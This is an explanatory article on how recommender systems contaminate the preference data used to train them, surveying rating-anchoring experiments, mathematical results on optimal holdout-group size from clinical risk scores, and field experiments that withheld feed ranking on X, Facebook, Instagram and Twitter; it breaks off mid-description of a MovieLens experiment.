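# Designs that keep preference data free of AI influence

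## How AI influence gets into records of what people want

A recommender system is software that selects which films, songs, articles or products from a large catalogue a person sees. It usually estimates what that person wants from preference signals, which are records of what people clicked, watched, bought or rated. Recommenders now select much of what people see, so these signals partly reflect the recommender's influence. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites a 2015 figure from Netflix that its recommender influences the choice behind about 80% of the hours people stream. If a company trains its next model on those hours, the model learns partly from the effects of the previous one.

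Contamination is the part of a preference signal that exists because an AI system selected the options, swayed the response or changed the person. Engineers and researchers have tried to reduce it by keeping a group of people away from the system, showing items at random, asking people to decide before they see any AI output, or correcting the logs afterwards with statistics. How much each method can help depends on how the contamination got in.

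### The feedback loop

Chen and colleagues write person *i*'s rating of film *m* as a sum of four parts:

$$y_{im} = q_m + \mu_i + \tau_{im} + \varepsilon_{im}$$

Here $q_m$ is the film's general appeal, $\mu_i$ is how generously the person uses the scale, $\tau_{im}$ is the match between this person and this film, and $\varepsilon_{im}$ is the noise of the occasion (mood, company, the difficulty of expressing an experience as a star rating). A recommender has only the sum of these terms and has to estimate each one from it. It can estimate a film's general appeal accurately from many ratings of that film, and a person's generosity from a long history of their ratings. The personal match is harder to estimate, and the standard technique, collaborative filtering, uses the records of other people with similar histories.

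Some of those records are explicit signals, meaning ratings, which people normally give after watching or using an item. Others are implicit signals, meaning views, clicks and purchases. Implicit signals are far more plentiful but weaker, because most of them come before the person has any experience of the item. For example, many confirmed purchases are followed by a one-star review.

The system then uses its estimates to decide what to show. People respond to what they see, and engineers retrain the model on the logged responses. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022), in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, divide this loop at the point where a person consumes an item. Before that point, the system is meant to influence people, since a recommendation that changed nobody's choice would be useless. Afterward, designers assume that a rating reflects only the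 person's experience of the item, so they treat the ratings as ground truth.

The loop also distorts the tests that companies run on their own systems. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, describe it from inside the games company Roblox as a flywheel of production models, user data and training pipelines. When engineers test a new model on a small share of traffic, it has to work with data that the existing model shaped, so the comparison often favors the existing model. Longer-run effects are harder to observe on a live platform, so researchers often turn to simulation, as *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes.

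Even the log of what the system showed can be incomplete. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, audited six months of records from a mobile news app, with 1,583 user profiles, 95,143 recommended items and 17,512 clicks. The article a person clicked appeared in the logged recommendation lists 11.29% of the time, compared with 9.13% for a baseline matched by date. Many clicks came through headlines, category tabs, search and other parts of the app. The log also listed the recommendations generated for a user that day without showing whether the user had scrolled to them. Correcting for exposure requires knowing what users saw, which an ordinary operational log may not record.

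### Four routes of contamination

Selective exposure contaminates preference data because people can respond only to what the system showed them. If a music app never plays fado to a listener who would love it, the data won't show that liking, and the gap will look like indifference. Adomavicius and colleagues call the result non-representative data. The gaps are also systematic, because a recommender is designed to show the items it predicts a person will like.

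Immediate influence occurs when a recommendation or an AI answer changes the response being recorded. For example, a viewer finishes a film she would have given three stars, sees that the app predicted she would give it 4.5, and gives it four. Adomavicius and colleagues call this effect on ratings given after consumption "preference pollution". Recommendations can also influence what people choose. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022), a preregistered field experiment on the film-recommendation site MovieLens, found that recommending a film raised consumption more than exposure alone did. A record of which films people were shown therefore captures only part of a recommendation's effect.

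Lasting change is contamination that persists after the system is switched off, because earlier exposure changed a person's tastes, habits, skills or contacts. For example, someone whose video feed filled up with baking clips last winter might now own a stand mixer and shop for flour by brand, even on sites that recommend nothing. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, by Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, calls one version of this preference amplification, in which a person's interests narrow toward the recommended content. The paper offers a theoretical framework for how this narrowing could happen, but doesn't establish how common it is.

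Spillover reaches people who do not use the system, through others who do or through what gets produced. For example, a man with no streaming account might buy a novel because a colleague kept talking about the adaptation, which her app had promoted to her for weeks. Chen and colleagues note that a friend's enthusiasm can shape what people expect of a film, and that a platform learns of it only if the person reports it.

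### Comedies and documentaries

A small example shows the difference between two of these routes. Suppose a system shows comedies 900 times and documentaries 100 times, and people click on 20% of the comedy showings and 30% of the documentary showings.

| | Showings | Click rate | Clicks in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comedies, at the start | 900 | 20% | 180 |
| Documentaries, at the start | 100 | 30% | 30 |
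| Comedies, months later | 900 | 30% | 270 |
| Documentaries, months later | 100 | 20% | 20 |

At the start, the log holds six comedy clicks for every documentary click, although people are more likely to click on a documentary when shown one. If each genre had been shown 500 times, the same click rates would have produced 100 comedy clicks and 150 documentary clicks.

Feedback can entrench the error or reduce it, depending on the rule that turns clicks into showings. If the system always shows the category with the most clicks, the next 1,000 showings are all comedies. They bring in 200 clicks but no evidence about documentaries, so the new data cannot reveal the mistake. If the system instead divides its showings in proportion to past clicks, documentaries get about 143 showings in the next round and 200 in the round after, and the error shrinks without outside correction.

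Dividing clicks by showings corrects the first two rows and recovers the 20% and 30% click rates. This works only if the documentaries were shown to a representative sample of users. If the system targeted people it had already classified as documentary fans, 30% is the click rate among those people only. Statistical reweighting of logs generalizes this division by accounting for how likely each person was to see each option.

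Suppose that months of these recommendations reverse the rates, so that people click 30% of the comedies and 20% of the documentaries. Dividing clicks by showings still correctly shows that these people now prefer comedies. The problem is now that their tastes have changed, and reweighting the later rows can't recover their earlier preference. Learning what they would have wanted without the system requires evidence from comparable people who didn't use it during those months, or a model of how tastes change. The log from the start is only a partial substitute, since tastes can also shift over several months for reasons unrelated to recommendations.

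### Experiments on displayed ratings

Immediate influence is the easiest of the four routes to study in a laboratory, because the response follows the cause within minutes. In 2013, Gediminas Adomavicius, Jingjing Zhang and two co-authors reported three laboratory experiments in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*. They tested whether the rating a system displays acts as an anchor, a number that pulls later judgments toward itself.

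In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known situation comedy and rated it on a five-star scale. Everyone outside a control group also saw a rating that the system had supposedly predicted for them, but the researchers had set it at random to either 1.5 or 4.5 stars. People who saw 4.5 before watching gave the episode 3.48 stars on average, those who saw 1.5 gave it 2.78, and the control group gave it 3.22. Showing the number after the episode instead of before it made no significant difference, which suggests that the number affects how people choose a rating and has little effect on how they experience the show. When the researchers introduced the system as an early test version, the averages were 3.08 for people shown the high number and 2.83 for those shown the low one, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. People apparently gave the number more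 weight when they trusted its source more.

The second experiment, with 197 people, used a working recommender. For each person, it chose a show they had not seen and predicted their rating. The researchers showed some people the unaltered prediction, some a prediction raised or lowered by 1.5 stars, and some no prediction. Ratings averaged 0.40 stars above the original prediction in the raised group and 0.12 below it in the lowered group. Showing the unaltered prediction had no visible effect on the average rating, which was 0.13 stars above the prediction for people who saw it and 0.14 above for people who saw none.

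In the third experiment, 61 people rated a series of jokes, 40 of which came with a predicted rating. The researchers had raised or lowered 30 of those predictions by between half a star and one and a half stars. Ratings moved by about 0.35 stars for each star of shift, in a roughly linear relationship, and Adomavicius and colleagues give this figure as the size of the effect in their later review. The two television experiments imply smaller effects of 0.23 and 0.17 stars per star, because displays three stars apart produced rating gaps of 0.70 and 0.52 stars. People also varied widely in the joke experiment. The correlation between the shift and a person's response ranged from −0.27 to 0.87, so at least one person's ratings tended to move in the opposite direction to the shift.

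If the 0.35 estimate is right and ordinary prediction errors pull ratings as much as the artificial ones, a viewer who would have given a film 3 stars but sees a prediction of 4 will enter 3.35. The prediction was off by 1 star, but the recorded error is 0.65. The company therefore overestimates its system's accuracy and trains the next model on the 3.35. *Longitudinal Impact of Preference Biases on Recommender Systems' Performance* (Zhou, Zhang and Adomavicius, 2024) reports simulations in which biases of this kind made predictions significantly worse over time, and historical ratings alone were unlikely to be enough to remove them.

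In experiments where participants named their own price for digital songs, one extra star in the displayed rating also raised what they would pay by almost 20%, even though they had to listen to a sample first. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019) tested seven other ways of displaying the rating. Graphical displays weakened the bias, but none of the designs removed it. In the three laboratory experiments of *Effects of Personalized and Aggregate Top-N Recommendation Lists on User Preference Ratings* (2021), a list of top recommendations without ratings produced no discernible bias in the ratings people gave afterwards. Such a list still influences what people watch in the first place, so it doesn't reduce selective exposure.

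Most of this evidence comes from one team, which has repeated the basic result with television shows, songs and jokes. Other teams' work offers some support. Cosley and colleagues (2003) found that people re-rating films they had already seen shifted their ratings toward an altered prediction. Köcher, Jugovac and colleagues (2019) found in *New Hidden Persuaders* that product recommendations can anchor consumers' decisions, which is a related effect but not a direct replication of the star-rating experiments. It is unclear how long the effect lasts in a person's mind, and according to the 2022 review, little research had looked at delays of a day, a week or a month. The duration matters less for training data, because the rating is logged at once and stays in the log.

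### What a clean record can mean

People's choices are always influenced by something. Adomavicius and colleagues observe that film ratings would be skewed even without a recommender, because people find films through trailers, critics and friends and mostly watch what they expect to enjoy. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random" because whether a rating exists depends on what the rating would have been. A record can therefore be free only of a specific influence, such as a particular ranking, a displayed prediction, or several months of exposure to one system.

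The designs fall into four families.

- A holdout group is a randomly chosen set of people from whom the operator withholds the system, so that their behavior can serve as a comparison or as training data.
- Exploration means deliberately showing some options at random, or more often than the system's predictions warrant, in order to learn how people respond to them.
- Statistical correction works on data that already exist and estimates what people would have done if the system had chosen differently, or had not steered them.
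- An unassisted decision is one that a person records before seeing AI output on the case, or with the output withheld.

These designs can be judged by which of the four routes they close, how much they burden users and the operator, and whether they leave enough usable data. The last criterion is easy to underrate. Between March 2023 and May 2024, MovieLens used a homepage prompt to ask members how they expected to rate films they had not seen. Chen and colleagues report that the answers correlated 0.69 with the ratings members later gave, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions. But 98.8% of the 3.0 million prompts went unanswered, and only 551 of the 26,020 recorded guesses were followed by a rating that the researchers could use in their main comparison. The guesses were also not independent of the recommender, since earlier work on the same site had shown that recommendations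 shift what members expect.

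## Mathematical results on how many people to hold out

Everyone in a holdout group goes without a system that might have helped them, but a group that is too small yields too little data to train the next model. Medical statisticians have developed a theory of how to balance these two concerns. *Holdout Sets for Safe Predictive Model Updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2025) covers risk scores, which are formulas that estimate a patient's chance of a bad outcome from measurements such as age, blood pressure or an ultrasound scan. The researchers searched for earlier work on how large a holdout group should be and found none that directly addressed the question.

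### How a useful score spoils its own training data

If a high risk score leads a doctor to treat a patient and the treatment works, the bad outcome never appears in the records. A new score trained on those records will then rate similar patients as low-risk, and this distortion grows as the score and the treatment improve. Researchers call this performative prediction, because the prediction changes the outcome it was supposed to predict. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of QRISK3, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease and can prompt a prescription of statins.

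Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues illustrate the danger with a deliberately exaggerated case. Pre-eclampsia is a serious complication of pregnancy involving high blood pressure. Aspirin lowers the risk, and a score called ASPRE helps doctors decide who should take it. Suppose a group of women has a 60% risk under ordinary care, and giving aspirin to nearly all of them cuts it to 2%. A score retrained on the treated women puts their risk at about 2%. Doctors then stop paying such patients special attention, and the risk rises to perhaps 70%, higher than if the score had never existed.

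Repeated retraining does not necessarily solve the problem. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues identified conditions under which it settles into a stable state, where the score correctly predicts the outcomes it helps to produce. But a stable score can be a poor guide. Suppose a patient's risk is 50% untreated and 10% with full treatment, and the doctor treats more intensively when the score is higher. The score might settle at 30%, prompting a mild treatment that leaves the patient's risk at 30%. The prediction is then accurate even though the patient is undertreated. Similarly, a recommender could predict clicks very well because it causes many of them.

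### Why the missing information is hard to recover

In the theory, $f_t(x)$ is the probability of the bad outcome at time $t$ for a patient with characteristics $x$ when no score is in use, and $g_t(x;\rho)$ is the probability when doctors use a score $\rho$. Because $f$ describes ordinary care, some of these patients still receive aspirin. Doctors want to know $f$ because it is the patient's risk if they do nothing beyond ordinary care. Once every patient has a score, however, new data reflect only $g$.

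Statisticians cannot simply estimate $f$ before launch and keep the original score, because $f$ drifts as populations and medical practice change. If 10% of a group of scored patients now have the bad outcome, their risk without the score might be 40%, with doctors preventing three-quarters of the cases, or 20%, with doctors preventing half. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also assume that a more accurate score brings a larger benefit, but this adds only one equation about the population average, while $f$ has a separate value for every kind of patient. They show how to construct other functions that satisfy the same equation.

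Records of treatment are of limited help. Patients who had a score but took no aspirin can't stand in for a holdout group, because ordinary care includes some aspirin. Doctors may also respond to a high score by seeing the patient more often or ordering tests sooner, which is hard to record, and they notice things about patients that never enter the data. A holdout group can arise naturally if some doctors ignore the score, as long as they and their patients are typical. In simpler settings, where good records exist or nothing drifts, causal modeling could cost less than a holdout, according to the paper.

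Members of the team faced this problem when they updated a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions for most of Scotland's population. Nobody had planned a holdout, so they gave each patient the higher of the old score and a retrained one. This protects against underestimating risk but tends to overestimate it, and the error would grow with every further update. They considered this method satisfactory for one update but untenable in the longer term.

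### The cost of a given size

Let $N$ be the number of people who pass through the system in one update period, and $n$ the number held out. The total expected cost is

$$\ell(n) = k_1 n + k_2(n)(N-n)$$

The constant $k_1$ is the average cost for a person without a score, so the first term is the holdout group's total cost. The function $k_2(n)$ is the average cost for a person whose score was trained on $n$ held-out people, so the second term is the total cost for everyone else. "Cost" can mean the number of bad outcomes or include the expense of treatment.

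Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that a single best size exists under four conditions:

- The cost for a held-out person does not depend on how many others are held out.
- More training data makes the score more useful, so $k_2(n)$ falls as $n$ rises.
- Each additional person in the training data improves the score by less than the one before.
- A score trained on very few people is worse than no score, and one trained on enough people is better.

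The total loss then falls to a minimum as the held-out group grows, and rises afterwards. At the minimum, holding out one more person harms that person exactly as much as it benefits everyone else combined. Under weaker conditions a best size still exists, but there may be more than one.

A simple case has $k_2(n) = c + a/n$, where $c$ is the cost per person with a perfectly trained score and $a$ measures how much a shortage of data hurts. Substituting this into the cost function and setting the derivative to zero gives

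$$k_1 - c - \frac{aN}{n^2} = 0, \qquad n^* = \sqrt{\frac{aN}{k_1 - c}}$$

With $a = 5$ and $k_1 - c = 0.05$, a perfect score would prevent one bad outcome for every 20 people. The best holdout group is then 10,000 people out of 1 million, or 1%. For a population 100 times larger, the best holdout group is only ten times larger: 100,000 people out of 100 million, or 0.1%.

The table shows how many additional bad outcomes different sizes would produce among 1 million people, compared with a perfectly trained score for everyone.

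| People held out | Added outcomes in the holdout group | Added outcomes among everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 4,995 | 5,045 |
| 5,000 | 250 | 995 | 1,245 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 495 | 995 |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 245 | 1,245 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 45 | 5,045 |

Holding out twice or half the best number of people raises the total by only a quarter. For an error of the same number of people, though, holding out too few raises the total more than holding out too many. Holding out 9,000 too few adds about 4,050 outcomes, while 9,000 too many adds about 210, so the paper advises erring toward a larger group.

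### How costs grow with the population

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also compare a holdout with two common alternatives, keeping the old score and retraining it on everyone's data as though the score had changed nothing. They call the second naive updating. Here cost means the bad outcomes beyond those that would occur if doctors knew $f$ perfectly.

With a holdout, this cost can grow as slowly as $N^{2/3}$, but only if updates become more frequent as the population grows. Suppose that statisticians update the score $U$ times a year and hold out $n$ people each time. Apart from constants, there are three costs:

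- The held-out people bear a cost of $Un$.
- Errors from limited training data cost everyone else $N/n$.
- Drift between updates costs $N/U$.

Setting both $n$ and $U$ to $N^{1/3}$ makes each of the three equal to $N^{2/3}$. If the population grows a thousandfold, the cost then grows a hundredfold.

Such frequent updates are often impractical because outcomes can take months to observe, as in pregnancy. If the interval between updates is fixed, the cost grows in proportion to the population even with a holdout, because every score becomes slightly outdated before it is replaced. The best holdout size then grows as $\sqrt{N}$, as in the worked case. In very large populations, the cost of this strategy is almost as low as that of a hypothetical one on the same schedule that could observe outcomes under ordinary care without withholding the score from anyone.

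Without a holdout, the alternatives are to keep using the old score or to update it naively by training on outcomes that the current score has influenced. Both lead to at least a fixed loss per person, so the total loss grows at least linearly with the number of people. An old score becomes less accurate as $f$ drifts. Naive updating fails even without drift, because it alternates between accurate and inaccurate scores. When the current score is accurate, doctors use it to prevent many outcomes, so the next score, trained on the results, is badly wrong. When the current score is inaccurate, patients suffer while it is in use.

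These results apply to large populations and rest on assumptions that may fail. If the model is too simple to represent $f$ however much data it has, costs grow linearly whether or not there is a holdout. The wider claim that no method without a holdout can compete relies on certain information being missing, as it usually is, so it could fail where there are good enough records of what doctors did and why.

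### An estimate for pre-eclampsia

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied the theory to a hypothetical population of 5 million with about 80,000 pregnancies a year and an ASPRE score refitted every five years, so $N$ is about 400,000. They assumed that doctors give aspirin to the 10% of women with the highest assessed risk. The data behind the original score are not public, so they took the risk under ordinary care from published summaries and estimated $k_2(n)$ on synthetic data that resembled the original data.

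They then estimated the best size in two ways. One assumes that $k_2(n)$ follows a power law, $an^{-b}+c$. The other fits a flexible curve, which takes more effort but can still work if the power law is wrong. In the accepted manuscript of the journal article, the power-law method gives 12,684 pregnancies (90% interval 10,811 to 14,556), and the flexible method gives 13,313. The authors recommend about 12,000, or 3% of all pregnancies. Their abstract still gives around 10,000, which is closer to the power-law estimate of 10,271 (interval 8,103 to 12,438) in the preprint, *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022).

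The disagreement makes little practical difference, since the two methods in the accepted manuscript predict 8,177 and 8,164 cases over five years. Both versions of the paper also give inconsistent values for $k_1$, with 0.0235 and 0.022 in the preprint and 0.0235 and 0.02 in the accepted manuscript. The intended value is probably 0.0235, because the final comparison of risks uses 2.354%. The text also describes aspirin as reducing risk to 63% of its untreated level, but the calculation multiplies by 0.37, as if aspirin reduced risk by 63%. The example is a useful demonstration of the method, but a hospital would need to redo the estimate with real data. The team's R package, *OptHoldoutSize*, provides tools for this.

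### The objection that held-out patients lose a benefit

Doctors normally have a duty to use any accurate information that could help a patient, but a holdout group requires them to do without some of it for the benefit of other people. In the pre-eclampsia example, held-out women have a risk of 2.354% and the others 2.034%, which means about 41 additional cases among the 12,684 held out. These women keep their doctors and their access to aspirin, but the doctors are less likely to identify those who need it.

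Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that the alternatives are worse, because a holdout confines the harm to a small group, while without one the score becomes inaccurate for everybody. They estimate that with no score the whole population would have about 9,416 cases over five years, roughly 1,240 more than with the holdout strategy. A fairer comparison is with keeping the old score, but the number of cases avoided would then depend on how quickly that score loses accuracy, which their example does not estimate. They also accept that their argument fails where it is unacceptable for even one patient to go without a score, and they find a holdout easier to justify for conditions such as tooth decay.

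The reply shows that a holdout can reduce total harm, but it doesn't show that the women harmed by being held out share in the benefit. The authors recommend holding women out late in each five-year cycle so that the training data are fresh, but most of those pregnancies will be over by the time the improved score is ready.

Consent would answer part of the objection, but it biases the data. Chislett and colleagues compare three ways to form the group. A random sample without individual consent represents the population best. Holding out whole hospitals or regions gives patients in the same place equal care, but makes the quality of care depend on where people live. Volunteers agree to the loss, but they tend to differ from other patients, so a score trained on them may serve everyone else badly. Consent also doesn't justify serious harm to the people who give it. Chislett and colleagues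 lean toward random samples and say that holdouts may be trivial to set up where a prediction doesn't affect anyone's well-being, such as a social media platform's predictions of ad clicks.

### From pregnancies to platform users

For preferences, $f$ would describe what people choose without the recommender and $g$ what they choose with it. Like patients in ordinary care, held-out users still get something, perhaps a search box, a popularity chart or a list sorted by date. Their choices are free of the recommender's current selection and displayed predictions but are influenced by whatever replaced it.

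The biggest difference is that each pregnancy is largely a fresh case, while platform users stay for years. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues don't model long-term effects of treatment, and their advice to hold people out shortly before an update would work badly on a platform, because users' tastes and habits would already reflect years of recommendations. To reduce this influence, the operator would have to withhold recommendations for much longer, or from the day a person joins. If each person in the worked case had to spend 12 periods in the holdout instead of one, at the same cost per period, the best group size would fall from 10,000 to about 2,900, and the total additional cost would be about three and a half times as high. This estimate still assumes that the effects of earlier exposure fade.

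Users also influence one another. The medical theory assumes that a score has no effect on people who don't receive one. The paper considers this generally reasonable in medicine, but notes that doctors may learn how a score behaves and apply the lesson to unscored patients. It treats such learning as part of the drift in $f$. Doing the same for preference data would count the contamination as part of the natural preference. The system still influences a held-out user whose friends pass on what their feeds promoted, and a larger sample of such users would measure the same biased quantity more precisely. Holding out whole groups of friends would reduce this spillover, but friends resemble one another, so each additional person would add less information. Field experiments can measure the size of both problems on a given platform.

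Preference data are also sparser than pregnancy data, because every pregnancy has an outcome to record but a user responds to only a tiny part of a catalogue. Learning about many items could therefore require data from many more people. If the data requirement $a$ in the worked case were 100 times larger, the best holdout would grow from 1% to 10% of a population of 1 million.

Finally, the formula needs a value for $k_1 - c$, the loss to a person who goes without the system. Doctors can diagnose pre-eclampsia whether or not anyone calculated a score, but platforms often measure benefit by clicks and viewing time, which are contaminated. If a recommender has created a habit of watching more, an operator using this measure would count the absence of that habit as harm to the held-out users. Overstating the loss fourfold would halve the calculated size of the holdout group.

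## Field experiments that withhold recommendations or ranking

Several platforms and research teams have taken a recommender or ranked feed away from real users, or withheld it from the start. Their results are hard to compare because companies use the word "holdout" for groups with very different histories. Spotify's *What is a Holdout Group?*, a glossary entry for the company's experimentation software, uses it for the 1–5% of users whom a team keeps on an old version of a product while everyone else gets the new features. "Hold-back" is a better name for such a group, since its members still use the old recommender.

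| Group | What its members have used | Who decides membership | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never exposed | No version of the system | Chance | The 1% of users whom Twitter left on a chronological feed in 2016 |
| Switched off | The system, often for years, and then a replacement | Chance | Facebook and Instagram users whom researchers moved to a chronological feed in 2020 |
| Hold-back | An older version of the system | Chance | Netflix subscribers who kept the early 2025 recommender |
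| Opt-outs | Usually the system for a while, and then a replacement | The users themselves | People on X who chose the chronological tab |

An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, suggests that exposure to a system has lasting effects, and that people who have just lost it behave differently from people who never had it. If that is right, a company can't wait until it needs a holdout group and then create one by taking the system away from some users.

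### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X let users choose between two feeds. The chronological one showed posts from accounts a person followed, newest first. The algorithmic one, which was the default, added posts from other accounts, moved some posts up and hid others. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that used this choice and was run without the company's involvement.

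The polling firm YouGov recruited Americans who said they used X at least several times a month. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and paid them $2.50 for staying on it and returning for a final survey. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, 3,759 (76%) were using the algorithmic feed before the assignment and 1,206 (24%) the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of switching the algorithm off in the first group and on in the second. About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

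The table gives the difference between people who switched and people who stayed, in standard deviations. Higher attitude scores are more conservative.

| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Index of attitudes to policies and current events | +0.12 (p = 0.004) | +0.02 (p = 0.45) |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | 0.00 (p = 0.82) | 0.00 (p = 0.88) |
| Conservative share of accounts followed | +0.17 (p = 0.015) | +0.01 (p = 0.85) |
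| Engagement with X | +0.14 (p = 0.014) | −0.06 (p = 0.08) |

A shift of 0.12 standard deviations is small but visible in answers to individual questions. For example, 41% of people who switched to the algorithm had a negative view of Ukraine's president, compared with 33% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Among people who had started on the algorithm, the figure was 40% or 41% whichever feed they were assigned. So the newly exposed people came to hold this view about as often as the long-exposed people, although the two groups also differed in other ways.

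The half of the experiment that tested switching off had three times as many people as the other half, so a small sample does not explain why it found no effect. The p-value implies a 95% interval of about −0.03 to +0.06 for the attitude index, which excludes the −0.12 expected from a full reversal.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. They used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts in each feed. In the algorithmic feed, 27% of posts came from political activists and 11% from news organizations. In the chronological feed, the shares were 22% and 27%. People who switched to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists. People who switched away from it did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed, so they kept seeing posts from those accounts.

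At the end of the study, the researchers also compared participants' chronological feeds, including those of people who had been using the algorithmic feed and were not seeing the chronological one. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, using the algorithm for seven weeks raised the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds by 9 percentage points, or 60%, which implies a rise from about 15% to 24%.

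This is a serious problem for a company that hopes to collect clean data by turning off the ranking for some users. It can log what they click in a plain list of posts, but the earlier ranking helped determine which posts are in that list. A follow is also a preference signal, and a model that learns from follows will treat the algorithm's past suggestions as the person's own taste. Turning off the system ends its current selection and its immediate influence on responses but does not undo lasting change, so people who previously used the system are a poor substitute for people who never had it.

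The experiment didn't switch the algorithmic feed on and then off again for anyone, so its account of what persists combines evidence from two different groups. Those who started on the chronological feed had chosen it. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the data so that the two starting groups matched on age, education and other measured traits, and the asymmetry remained, but an unmeasured trait such as a desire for control could affect both the choice of feed and the response to it. Many of the people who started on the chronological feed had probably used the algorithmic one before, because Twitter introduced ranking in 2016. The 0.12 might partly measure renewed exposure, and the effect of a first exposure could be larger or smaller. The results also appear to come mainly from Republicans and independents, and they cover one platform in one summer.

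### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports the best-known experiment on switching off a feed algorithm. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta during the 2020 US election to move a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. Over the three-month study period, these users saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends. Their political knowledge, polarization and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

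The algorithms may have had little influence on attitudes, or they may have already changed attitudes in ways that three months without them was not enough to reverse. The experiment can't distinguish between these interpretations because everyone in it had used the algorithm beforehand. The X results make the second more plausible, but the platforms, years and algorithms differ. Gauthier and colleagues point to some further evidence from experiments in which people left Facebook altogether, and so lost the accounts they followed as well as the ranking. Deactivation in 2018 reduced political polarization. Deactivation before the 2020 election lowered self-reported net votes for Trump, though the estimate missed the significance threshold set in advance.

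Guess and colleagues also found that people on the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active. This is bad for the operator, and it means that each held-out person supplies fewer signals. It is less clear whether it is bad for the user. In the X experiment, neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off significantly affected people's reported wellbeing, even though switching it on raised engagement.

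### People who opt out

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling. People who choose that version might seem to provide a holdout group without the company having to deny anyone personalization.

People who opt out are not typical users, however. In the X experiment, people who started on the chronological feed were slightly older than the others (an average of 51.6 years vs. 50.1), more likely to have a college education (63% vs. 56%), and more likely to use X for hard news (73% vs. 68%). They also used X more often. A model trained on their clicks would overestimate the general demand for news. Reweighting can correct for traits the company has measured, but the decision to opt out may itself reflect the preferences the company wants to learn about. Many people who opt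 out also keep follows and habits they formed while using the system, and a feed without profiling can still rank posts by overall popularity.

An opt-out is more useful as a tool for experiments. Gauthier and colleagues could study X independently only because any user could change feeds. Users normally choose a feed by taste, but paying randomly chosen people to use a particular one produced comparable groups. Researchers could do the same with the European option, though most of their participants would already have used the personalized system.

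### Groups that never had the system

Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts used an early version of the never-exposed group in Music Lab, a website they built to study how songs become hits. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), they reported on 14,341 people who could listen to and download unfamiliar songs. Some participants saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song, while those in the independent condition chose without seeing these counts.

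The researchers also split the participants who saw download counts into several "worlds", each with its own counts, so that a song could succeed in one and fail in another. Seeing the counts widened the gap between popular and unpopular songs and made success harder to predict. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the results for the rest varied widely. The downloads in the independent condition therefore measured each song's appeal without distortion from other visitors' choices.

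Music Lab withheld popularity information, which was the same for everyone in a given world, rather than personal recommendations. Its independent condition was unusually clean because the songs were unfamiliar and participants had little chance to influence one another outside the site. A commercial platform can't easily reproduce these conditions, since its users return every day and know one another. Even in Music Lab, participants' general taste in music still came from years of radio, friends and record shops.

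Twitter created the closest large-scale equivalent. When it began to personalize its home timeline in 2016, it left a random 1% of users worldwide on the chronological version. Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, most of whom worked at the company, studied this group four years later. It included nearly 2 million daily active accounts, and they compared it with a sample of 4% of the remaining users. Their measure, amplification, is how much more likely people with the ranked timeline were to see a given set of posts:

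$$A = \frac{\text{share of the ranked group who saw the posts}}{\text{share of the chronological group who saw them}} - 1$$

They counted a post as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. This records exposure much better than a list of what the system generated for a user, which was all the news app in Park's audit had.

In six of the seven countries studied, ranking amplified the largest mainstream party of the right more than that of the left. The biggest gap was in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. This means people with ranked timelines were 2.67 times as likely to see Conservative posts as people without, and 1.43 times as likely to see Liberal ones. Ranking nearly doubled the Conservatives' reach relative to the Liberals'. Comparisons of individual politicians showed no significant link between party and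 amplification. The party and individual results can differ because a party's combined reach depends on how much its members' audiences overlap.

These results measure how strongly a ranking system can change what people get to respond to. They are weaker evidence of what people wanted, because the study compared what the two groups saw, not what they liked or chose. A chronological feed is also biased, because it gives more space to accounts that post often.

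Even this group was not entirely free of Twitter's algorithms, since Huszár and colleagues note that the platform also selected content algorithmically outside the home timeline. People in the ranked group could turn personalization off, and Twitter had used earlier differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the system under study kept changing. A company has to plan a group like this before it launches a system. If it didn't, it can start again with new users, although they will bring tastes and habits from other platforms.

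### Choosing with less information

People without recommendations may also choose differently because they know less about their options. The MovieLens experiment in *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* tested this by withholding recommendations for particular films from each person, rather than all recommendations from particular people. An earlier version of the paper, *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022), describes the procedure.

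For each of 1,006 users, the researchers took the 750 unwatched films with the highest predicted ratings and sorted them into groups of three with nearly equal predictions. They then randomly assigned one film from each group to each of three sets.

- Films in the recommendation set could appear among the user's "top picks", and the researchers also asked about some of them in surveys.
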